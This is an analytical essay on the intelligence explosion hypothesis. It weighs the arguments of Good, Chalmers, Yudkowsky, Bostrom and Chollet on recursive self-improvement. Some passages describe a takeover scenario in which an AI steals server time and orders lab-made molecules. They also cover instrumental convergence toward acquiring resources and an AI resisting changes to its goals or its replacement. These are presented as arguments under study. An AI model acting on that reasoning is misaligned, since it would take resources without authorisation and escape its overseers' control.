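# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and whether an AI can change its own situation

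## What the hypothesis claims and the terms needed to judge it

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of improving AI, each improvement will speed up the next, and AI ability will quickly pull far ahead of human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades, few academics took an interest in it. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that most discussion had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. The hypothesis has since become a practical matter for AI companies, whose systems now write much of the code for their successors.

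An old objection to the hypothesis is that intelligence depends on a body, tools, a culture and an environment, so no mind can improve much by working on itself alone. The usual reply is that an AI could change these things too. That leaves open whether an AI that can gain new inputs, use tools and alter its own design would improve faster and faster, or improve for a while and then slow down.

### How current AI systems work

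The systems in question are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights. In the first phase of training, they have the network predict each next fragment of text, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the network can write and program fairly well. In later training on mathematics and coding, models now generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from whether the attempts succeed, as Chan, Winter and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A training run can take three months or more.

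Much work comes before that run. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark), an account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). The public never sees most of the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The gains from such experiments are largely in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same level of ability with less computing power. According to the same paper, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of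 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the model means giving it text and reading its output. A company can run many copies at once, and no copy retains information from one task to the next unless another program stores that information.

A model by itself produces only output such as text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, an ordinary program that supplies instructions, memory and tools. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available commands. When the model's reply contains a command, such as one to search the web or run code, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle can go on for hours. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", its word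 for the scaffold, operating in an environment of tasks and rules.

### What an AI could change

Given this anatomy, "an AI that improves itself" can mean several things.

Self-modification can mean changing the scaffold while the model inside stays the same. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews one such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code that organises its own work and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. These changes are quick and inexpensive, but any gain has to come from making better use of the same weights.

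An AI changing its own situation can mean changing weights or training, either its own or a successor's. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and has it make that code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast. Claude did not alter itself in this test, but it did the kind of work that benefits a successor, and this indirect route also counts. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, so it need not involve one AI rewriting itself.

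Hardware is another candidate. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps engineers design chips, and better chips train and run better AI. These gains arrive slowly because they typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

Finally, an AI's outside circumstances can change. When a company's models improve, its revenue grows, and it can afford more chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The AI doesn't have to change its own design or even intend this effect, since the money comes from customers and managers decide to spend it.

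A system's situation is everything outside its design that its performance depends on: data, tools, hardware, money, permissions and other agents. (Hardware is listed separately above because of its long delays.) Self-modification is when a system changes its own tools, code, weights or training, or those of its successor. Tools can therefore belong to either category. A search engine that an agent only uses is part of its situation, but writing a program and adding it to its own scaffold is self-modification. The distinction matters for the old objection because being able to change one does not make a system able to change the other. For example, an agent does not gain a laboratory by rewriting its scaffold, and buying more chips does not make a company's present model any better at research.

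All four kinds of change already occur in some form, with people directing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, lists writing training code, designing hardware architectures and generating synthetic training data among the routine uses of AI in AI development.

None of this is recursive by itself. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

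X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

where X(k) is version k of whatever is to get better, Φ(k) is the feedback on how it performed, and I(k) is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. If the improver stays the same from round to round, X may get better for some time while the capacity to make it better does not. For Liu and colleagues, self-improvement is recursive only when the improver improves too. Anthropic's threshold is higher still: an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, a point the company said in June 2026 it had not reached. A looser sense is more practical for comparing arguments. Recursive self-improvement is then AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, repeated over successive systems, which leaves open how much people contribute and whether the pace rises.

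### Three definitions of an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad breaks hypotheses of this kind into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Authors who use the term "intelligence explosion" differ enough on what the growth must look like that the same future could count as an explosion for one but not another.

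Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a machine that far exceeds every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". This passage defines the outcome by how far machines exceed human ability and gives no rate. Chalmers later defined the end point as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and said the final step towards it may take decades.

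Chan and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, define an explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, measured against the fairly steady progress of recent years. At ten times the old speed, a year's progress takes about five weeks. The definition sets no end point, so a burst that packed five years of progress into six months and then stopped would qualify, whatever level AI had reached relative to people. It excludes an explosion that takes decades, which Chalmers allows. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise test for an explosion still has to be developed.

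Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is also known as singular growth. In an example from Chalmers, each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and somewhat more intelligent. The first machine therefore takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers adds that this is physically impossible, and Chan and colleagues agree that real constraints prevent infinite progress. Singular growth is thus a property of equations that helps economists sort their models, and a model with this property can describe the world only up to some limit.

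The unqualified term "intelligence explosion" is best understood as referring to pace. An explosion in this sense is physically possible, and observers could at least roughly recognise it while it was happening.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Two weaker claims are easily confused with it. The first is that AI will cause a speed-up. For example, AI ability, on some agreed scale, might double every year until new AI tools make researchers more productive, and every six months from then on. The second is that progress will keep accelerating, but only while spending grows. The doubling time might keep falling, to five months and then four, because a company keeps adding chips and staff.

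Even self-sustaining acceleration may fall well short of an explosion. If the doubling time dropped from six months to five over a decade, few people would notice. The acceleration can also fade, since a strong feedback loop may later run into a shortage. Nor does it have to produce a singularity, in which ability becomes infinite by a fixed date. If successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the doubling times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ability remains finite at every date.

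Chan and colleagues hold that an explosion driven by software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration, but nobody has shown that such acceleration would be enough to cause one. Evidence of a speed-up establishes even less, because a speed-up may not sustain itself. By September 2026, AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

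### The premises and the positions

To get from "AI helps to build AI" to an explosion that leaves people behind across the board, one needs six premises.

1. AI can do AI research. It has to carry out so much of the engineering, and of the choice of experiments, that human labour no longer sets the pace.
2. Better AI does this research better.
3. The gain per round does not shrink too fast. Endless improvement is not enough here: gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never stop, and their total never exceeds 1. Economists express the balance as the returns to research effort, or r, which compares what added research labour yields with how fast ideas get harder to find. Above 1, fully automated progress speeds up.
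4. AI systems, or the companies that run them, can obtain missing inputs or replace them. Otherwise one scarce input becomes a bottleneck and holds back the whole process however much the others grow. Data and the computing power for experiments are the usual suspects.
5. Rounds can be short. The generation time is the time from one system to the better one it helps to build, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that singular growth is impossible unless it rapidly approaches zero.
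6. Skill at AI research carries over to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which it does not: algorithms become more efficient at an accelerating rate, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy lag behind.

Most of these questions are empirical. Experiments and company records could in principle show whether AI can do the research, how quickly the gains shrink, how much the missing inputs cost and how long a round lasts.

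Other parts are at least partly conceptual. The claim that better AI is better at AI research is true by definition for Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything, including machine design. For an actual system with uneven abilities, the claim is factual, and it is doubtful if Liu and colleagues are right that a system can get better at tasks without getting better at improving. The premise about carry-over assumes that there is some general ability for research skill to carry over to. Chalmers concedes that the classical argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and a critic can reject that assumption without new data. The premise about inputs has a similar problem, because if tools and culture are part of intelligence, there may be no clean line between an AI and the inputs it lacks.

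How much each premise matters also depends on the definition. Good's outcome does not strictly need short rounds, because a climb lasting a century would still leave human intelligence far behind. An explosion of pace needs either rounds of months or less, or very large gains in each round. It could arguably occur without much carry-over, in systems that improved rapidly at coding and AI research but at little else, although its consequences would then be narrower.

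There are four positions on these premises. The classical one, proposed by Good and restated by Chalmers, is that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better designer, and so on. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, objects that intelligence is always part of a broader system and that believers in an explosion picture it as a "brain in jar". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and disputes that phrase in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chan and colleagues consider a workforce of automated researchers instead of a single mind. They argue that these researchers would build better AI, which would enlarge and improve the workforce, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an explosion even without new hardware. Thorstad expects the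 improvement loop to weaken as it repeats, because good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks appear.

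## The classical argument that a machine could design a better machine

Good needed only three sentences to state the argument, and Chalmers quotes them at the start of *The Singularity*. As premises and conclusions, they come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every human at every intellectual activity (by definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
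4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The two premises imply that the machine would be a better designer than people, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow, which Good called unquestionable. Chalmers supplies the missing reasoning. People designed the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it.

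The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be. If successive gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine would be more than about 21% better than the original. Good therefore assumed without argument that successive gains stay the same size or at least shrink slowly. The claim that people would fall far behind is safer, but only because an ultraintelligent machine is by definition far ahead of people, even before it designs anything.

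Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a route to such a machine. Engineers would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For slightly more money they could have a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical machine. At that point there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, by which Good meant one far faster than any before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would be useful mainly for retrieving information, translating and similar work. But he thought it "odds on" that there is no ceiling, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

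### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument as a set of premises so that a critic would have to name the one they reject. He uses AI to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ a system more intelligent than any human, and AI++ a superintelligence. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

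Chalmers argues that AI will arrive because the brain appears to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people create AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving the method yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is a better candidate because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's neural networks came from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

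The move from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument, with the missing assumption made explicit. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In symbols, let G(x) be the ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the greatest ability of any system that x could create. If system a is more able than system b, the thesis requires that

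G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Now suppose that people, written AI(0), can create a system AI(1) that is δ times as able as they are, with δ greater than 1. By the thesis, AI(1) can create a system at least δ times as able as the best one people could create. AI(1) is no better than that best one, so it can create a system at least δ times as able as itself. After n rounds,

G(AI(n)) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI(0))

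If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 rounds, but the formula does not include how long a round takes. To argue that the gain will come soon, and not just eventually, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence. Choosing a scale for intelligence is a harder problem, because whether gains are proportionate depends on the measure. The series 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles at every step, but its base-2 logarithms, 1, 2, 3 and 4, rise by a smaller percentage each time. Chalmers grants that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. His answer is to require a measure that fits the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

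Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first, perhaps scientific reasoning. The link can be indirect. For example, better programmers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

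### Where Chalmers thinks it could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles could prevent ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence may be close to the maximum, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain may be smaller than the last. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of these, but replies that small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing invented the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak support because it compares people at a single moment, whereas the thesis is about a long chain of designers, each facing the problems its predecessors could not solve. Thorstad does not find the argument particularly strong,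 according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

A correlation obstacle would keep an explosion in one ability, such as programming, from having much effect on others. Chalmers calls defeaters manifestation obstacles, which can be motivational or situational. People may decide against building AI+, or governments may forbid it. When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not forbid it, since a foreign power might then build it first. AI+ systems may also be disinclined to create successors. Chalmers considers motivational obstacles the most likely to prevent an explosion.

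Situational obstacles include disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of a resource such as energy. But he expects known energy sources to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks AI+ would probably find new ones. He thinks much the same is true of money and other social resources.

A footnote in the same paper matters more for the old objection. Chalmers admits that the line between a capacity blocked by circumstances and one that was never there is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. A machine might be able to design a better chip but have no access to a factory. If the missing factory is a defeater, the proportionality thesis survives, but only as a claim about what would happen if somebody supplied factories. If the machine instead counts as lacking the capacity to make better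 AI, the thesis is false of that machine. Neither classification determines whether the machine will get a factory.

### Seed AI and the returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for roughly the machine that starts this process, an AI that is slightly better than humans at general problem-solving and sets about designing better AIs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) replaced the picture of a particular machine with the economic question of how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. An AI, or a population of AIs, reinvests by putting its mental work into better algorithms, faster processors or more computing power, and so becomes capable of more mental work.

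Yudkowsky sorts the answers using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Uranium atoms are not intelligent, so the comparison only introduces the idea.

If the AI equivalent of k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This could happen if each further step in ability needed exponentially more work, so that returns grew only as the logarithm of effort. With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work would yield 3 units of improvement. Putting those 3 units back in would raise the yield to log(1,003), or about 3.001, and further rounds would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson.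 If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, an intelligence explosion follows.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not hundreds of times. This counts against any general law that steady gains in intelligence require exponentially growing hardware or effort, but it does not give a value of k for AI research. Yudkowsky calls the comparison of periods "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that difficulty almost certainly follows different curves for evolution and for human engineers.

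### Bostrom's ratio, with numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on the relevant chapter for a reading group, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it. From then on, the system puts more effort into improving itself as it becomes more intelligent, so its intelligence grows faster unless recalcitrance rises to match.

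*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) expresses the ratio as equations that show how much depends on this condition. Suppose intelligence I starts at 1 and recalcitrance R starts at 2. People contribute one unit of effort and the system contributes I units, so optimisation power is 1 + I. Growth then starts at (1 + 1)/2 = 1 unit a year, however R changes later.

| Recalcitrance R | As intelligence grows, R | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
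|---|---|---|---|
| 4/(1 + I) | falls | 3.0 | no finite value (limit at year 2) |
| 2 | stays the same | 2.3 | 296 |
| 1 + I | rises in line with effort | 2.0 | 11 |
| (1 + I)²/2 | rises faster than effort | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Benthall discusses constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth, and recalcitrance that rises linearly with intelligence, which gives linear growth. Falling recalcitrance gives singular growth. The four systems are still fairly close together after one year, so a short record of progress would be weak evidence about which one an observer was watching. Telling them apart is even harder in practice because, as Benthall points out, Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities.

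The ratio is true by definition, so the argument for a fast rise must rest on claims about its two parts. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance may be low around the human level. A project could buy far more hardware, an AI could read the whole internet, or one last insight could make everything else work. *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that developers would probably have used cheap hardware and existing text on the way to the human level. Developers of language models have trained them on huge amounts of text from the beginning, so much of the gain from reading came early. *Superintelligence 6* also lists the premise that recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom expects diminishing returns for some other routes, such as better diet and drugs that enhance thinking.

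Crossover may also be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible, and it would become strong only if the company's own products supplied most of what its work depends on.

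### Why an able agent would change its situation

These authors all picture a mind whose surroundings change as it improves. Yudkowsky counts it as reinvestment when an AI rewrites its code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. An agent pursuing a goal will look for a way around an obstacle, unlike a uranium pile, which does nothing to counter a rod inserted to absorb neutrons.

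This relies on a thesis about goals called instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. The thesis is that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with happy civilisations needs matter and energy, and so does one that wants to fill it with giant cheesecakes. Greater intelligence would also help both. Tools and extra copies of the agent serve most goals too, and a program needs only more computers to make copies of itself. In Hanson's model of an economy of emulated human brains, owners turn hardware into skilled workers almost at once by copying existing ones.

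In Yudkowsky's most concrete scenario, an AI first improves its software and buys or steals time on other people's servers. It then works out how to predict protein structures, emails orders to laboratories that make biological molecules, and uses the products to build ever finer machinery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved structure prediction, but the later steps have not followed. Solving that problem did not by itself give a system the means or the purpose to carry them out, and the scenario also requires the harder skill of designing proteins that can build things.

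An AI's ability to change its situation therefore does not follow from high ability alone. It takes further premises about goals, access and time.

Instrumental convergence describes what would help an agent that already has a goal, across many circumstances. A system that answers questions and then stops may be very capable without pursuing any goal. Even an agent with goals may have reason not to build a better machine. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The convergence thesis also implies that an agent will avoid changes to its future preferences, so an agent that cannot tell whether a successor would share its goals might prefer not to build one. Yudkowsky sets such questions aside and asks how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to do so as quickly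 as possible. This is a reasonable way to isolate the returns to self-improvement, but it gives a maximum speed, not a forecast. People can also supply the motive by asking the machine for a better design, as they do in Good's essay and as an AI company can.

**Access.** Skill at self-modification does not give a machine new inputs. Benthall shows this with a simple program that starts with a set of beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data come in. It can improve by calculating more accurately or quickly, by starting from better beliefs, or by getting better data. But its calculations can't become more accurate than perfect or faster than its hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way to improve its starting beliefs without evidence. Further improvement therefore requires better hardware or better data, and both depend on the environment. Benthall concludes that concern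 about an explosion is misplaced. That conclusion is too strong, because a limit matters only if it is near, and the model does not show how near it is. Yudkowsky assumes a good deal of access: the AI makes large gains on computing power that it already has or can rent at short notice, and no global body is watching for AIs that improve themselves.

In the 1942 Chicago Pile reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced that average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, new software resembles the immediate neutrons and new chip factories the delayed ones. Yudkowsky argues that an agent would favour quick investments even if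 each gained it little. A gain of 0.1% every hour, reinvested, multiplies ability about 6,300 times in a year, far more than a single hundredfold gain at the end of the year. This assumes that thousands of such gains are available in a row. If quick improvements run out early, the agent has to wait for new factories.

### One machine or many

The argument does not require a single machine that edits its own code. Chalmers writes of creators and the systems they create. I. J. Good expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition". By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to ask how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he called recursive self-improvement "only one input" to that question. AI had just become much better at the board game Go, very quickly, without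 anything Yudkowsky would call a seed AI.

The number of machines affects who ends up with the power. Yudkowsky sketches two extremes. In one, a few secretive projects have designs too different for them to exchange improvements. One project makes a breakthrough, and its seven-day lead grows until nobody else can catch up. In the other, many similar AIs trade improvements and rise together, so that most of each AI's progress comes from the others. An explosion is possible either way, but in the shared version an AI's situation includes all the other AIs, and the relevant returns are those of the whole group. Hanson doubts that such groups keep improving for long, arguing in *Fund UberTool?* that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly. In 2013 Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single AI, but he had begun to take the shared version more seriously, partly because chess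 programs had improved faster once programmers started to publish their code.

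## The argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and the replies

In the classical argument, intelligence is a property of a machine, which the machine can use to make itself more intelligent. François Chollet challenged this premise in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in a reply that MIRI published that December.

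Chollet's main claim is that a brain considered alone has no definite level of intelligence. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*), he contrasted intelligence with the height of a building, which can be measured without looking at anything else. Intelligence, he said, comes from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment. Improving only the brain is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, where output hardly rises because something else now limits it. On this view, intelligence can grow only if a mind, its senses and limbs, and its environment develop together.

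The essay supports this claim with a theorem, a thought experiment about an octopus, facts about human lives, and the record of science. These arguments are largely independent, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's most formal argument is based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specific to particular kinds of problem, and that general intelligence does not exist.

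Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Suppose the eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely. If the first two flips are heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, so every rule for predicting the third flip is right half the time. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row, so nobody can learn from experience in a world where all sequences are equally likely.

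Yudkowsky's reply is that we do not live in such a world. If a real coin has landed heads a million times, it is more likely to land heads next time too. His example of a method that exploits this is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and, at the start, treats every value of that chance as equally likely. After M heads and N tails,

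chance of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule doesn't require knowing in advance which way the coin is biased.

Yudkowsky compares Laplace's rule with two other predictors. The narrower one always gives heads a 73% chance, and the broader one is a person who also notices patterns. If each always bets on the side it considers likelier, their long-run success rates are as follows.

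| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Fair coin | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 73% | 73% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 50% | 67% |
| Person who also notices patterns | 73% | 93% | 50% | 100% |

All three predictors do equally badly on the fair coin, as the theorem requires. In the rest of the table, the more general predictor does at least as well as the narrower one. The disadvantage of generality is also small, since Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to settle near 73%, where the narrow predictor starts.

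This reply succeeds because the theorem applies only if every possible world counts equally, and an AI has to cope with just one, which is full of regularities. Chollet can still say that every intelligent system, including a person, is specialised to some degree. He said roughly this to Fridman, granting that all intelligent systems have some generality, and Yudkowsky agrees that people are not absolutely general. They disagree about how far generality can go, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

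### Octopuses and feral children

Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, because human brains are built for hands that grab and eyes that move with the head. He also cites feral children, who grow up without human company and cannot learn language afterwards. He acknowledges that the evidence on them is scarce, but takes it to show that human intelligence comes from an upbringing as well as a brain.

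In the octopus example, the part of the brain that controls movement may be unable to learn an unfamiliar body, or it may just start with strong expectations. Yudkowsky uses the coin to show that a learner with strong wrong expectations can still learn, though slowly. Suppose a version of Laplace's rule starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so that its first prediction is 73%, and the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time. After 100 typical flips the rule predicts 40%, after 1,000 it predicts 13%, and after 10,000 it predicts just under 8%. Yudkowsky also expects that a person at a console could use the rest of their intelligence to work out how to steer an octopus-like robot, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes.

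He responds to the example of feral children by pointing out that the brain's visual areas also fail to develop properly without light. Light was always present while humans evolved, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without it. The same is true of the company of other people. Feral children therefore show that a human brain needs company, but they don't show how much of its ability comes from that company or whether a designed mind would need it too.

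Both answers rely on Yudkowsky's best general point. He argues that even if a mind needs some experience, this does not show that it needs a lot, or that getting it would take decades rather than days. He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body. The point is sound, but nothing in his reply shows that a small amount of experience is enough for the tasks that matter most.

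The evidence from today's models is mixed. They need far more text than any child hears, so they depend heavily on human culture. But a developer can copy a trained model, while every newborn, as Yudkowsky notes, has to start from scratch.

### Why geniuses do not rule the world

Chollet argues that if problem-solving ability came mainly from the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and would hold extraordinary power, but they generally do not. He told Fridman that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. An equally gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.

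The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of this in a blog post in December 2017. He wrote that the individuals who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them, and he gave the prodigy William James Sidis as a sad example of someone whose intelligence was not enough. But Barak also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. An explosion might then need only many competent researchers working quickly, without any geniuses among them.

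Yudkowsky objects to the comparison because people differ from one another very little. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the normal size, and it did not run 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had a complex mental ability that other people lack. If such an ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts much. A whole species therefore tends to share its complex abilities. The best human mind is a poor guide to the best possible one, just as the most intelligent chimpanzee is a poor guide to whether humans can reach the Moon.

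That refutes the argument from geniuses, but the comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky less than he suggests. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their surroundings as well as their brains, and reaching the Moon required writing, mathematics and a large industry. Surroundings are not the whole explanation either, since chimpanzees that live among people do not learn engineering. The most likely explanation is that a better brain allowed humans to build much better surroundings, which then made each brain more effective. That process is a good precedent for a large gain in ability but a poor one for a fast gain, because by Barak's count our species has existed for 200,000 years.

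### One machine against a civilisation

No person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet argues that if humans ever do, it will be the work of civilisation as a whole, with billions of people working over thousands of years and using books, computers and mathematics. He sees no reason why a single superhuman AI could design an intelligence greater than its own when no single human can.

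This exposes a gap in the classical argument. I. J. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any individual person, however clever, but a large group would have designed it. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer is not necessarily better than thousands of engineers building on the work of earlier ones. To show that the machine could design one better than itself, one has to compare it with the whole group that built it.

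Yudkowsky replies that Chollet needs the general premise that once civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further. Chess and Go are counterexamples. AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind first beat top Go players, started from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero followed less than two years later, with a simpler design and no human games. By playing against itself, it far surpassed every human player in three days, although people had been refining their play for many centuries.

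Yudkowsky adds that human brains combine poorly. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky argues that human speech carries too little information to combine many brains into one good player.

These cases refute the general premise. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because Go is unusually convenient for a machine. Its rules fit in a short program, every game has a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games. AlphaGo Zero needed surroundings too, but its designers could simulate all of them inside the computer. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and general problem-solving, since human civilisation also taught itself. But civilisation learned by trying things out on real crops, metals and diseases, which it had no way to simulate.

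Mathematics is more like Go, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model solved long-open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about covering a network with loops. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the model had learned from human writing, but it went beyond what human mathematicians had achieved with decades of effort. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because a program can score a new training method automatically, but only after an experiment that may use a lot of computing power.

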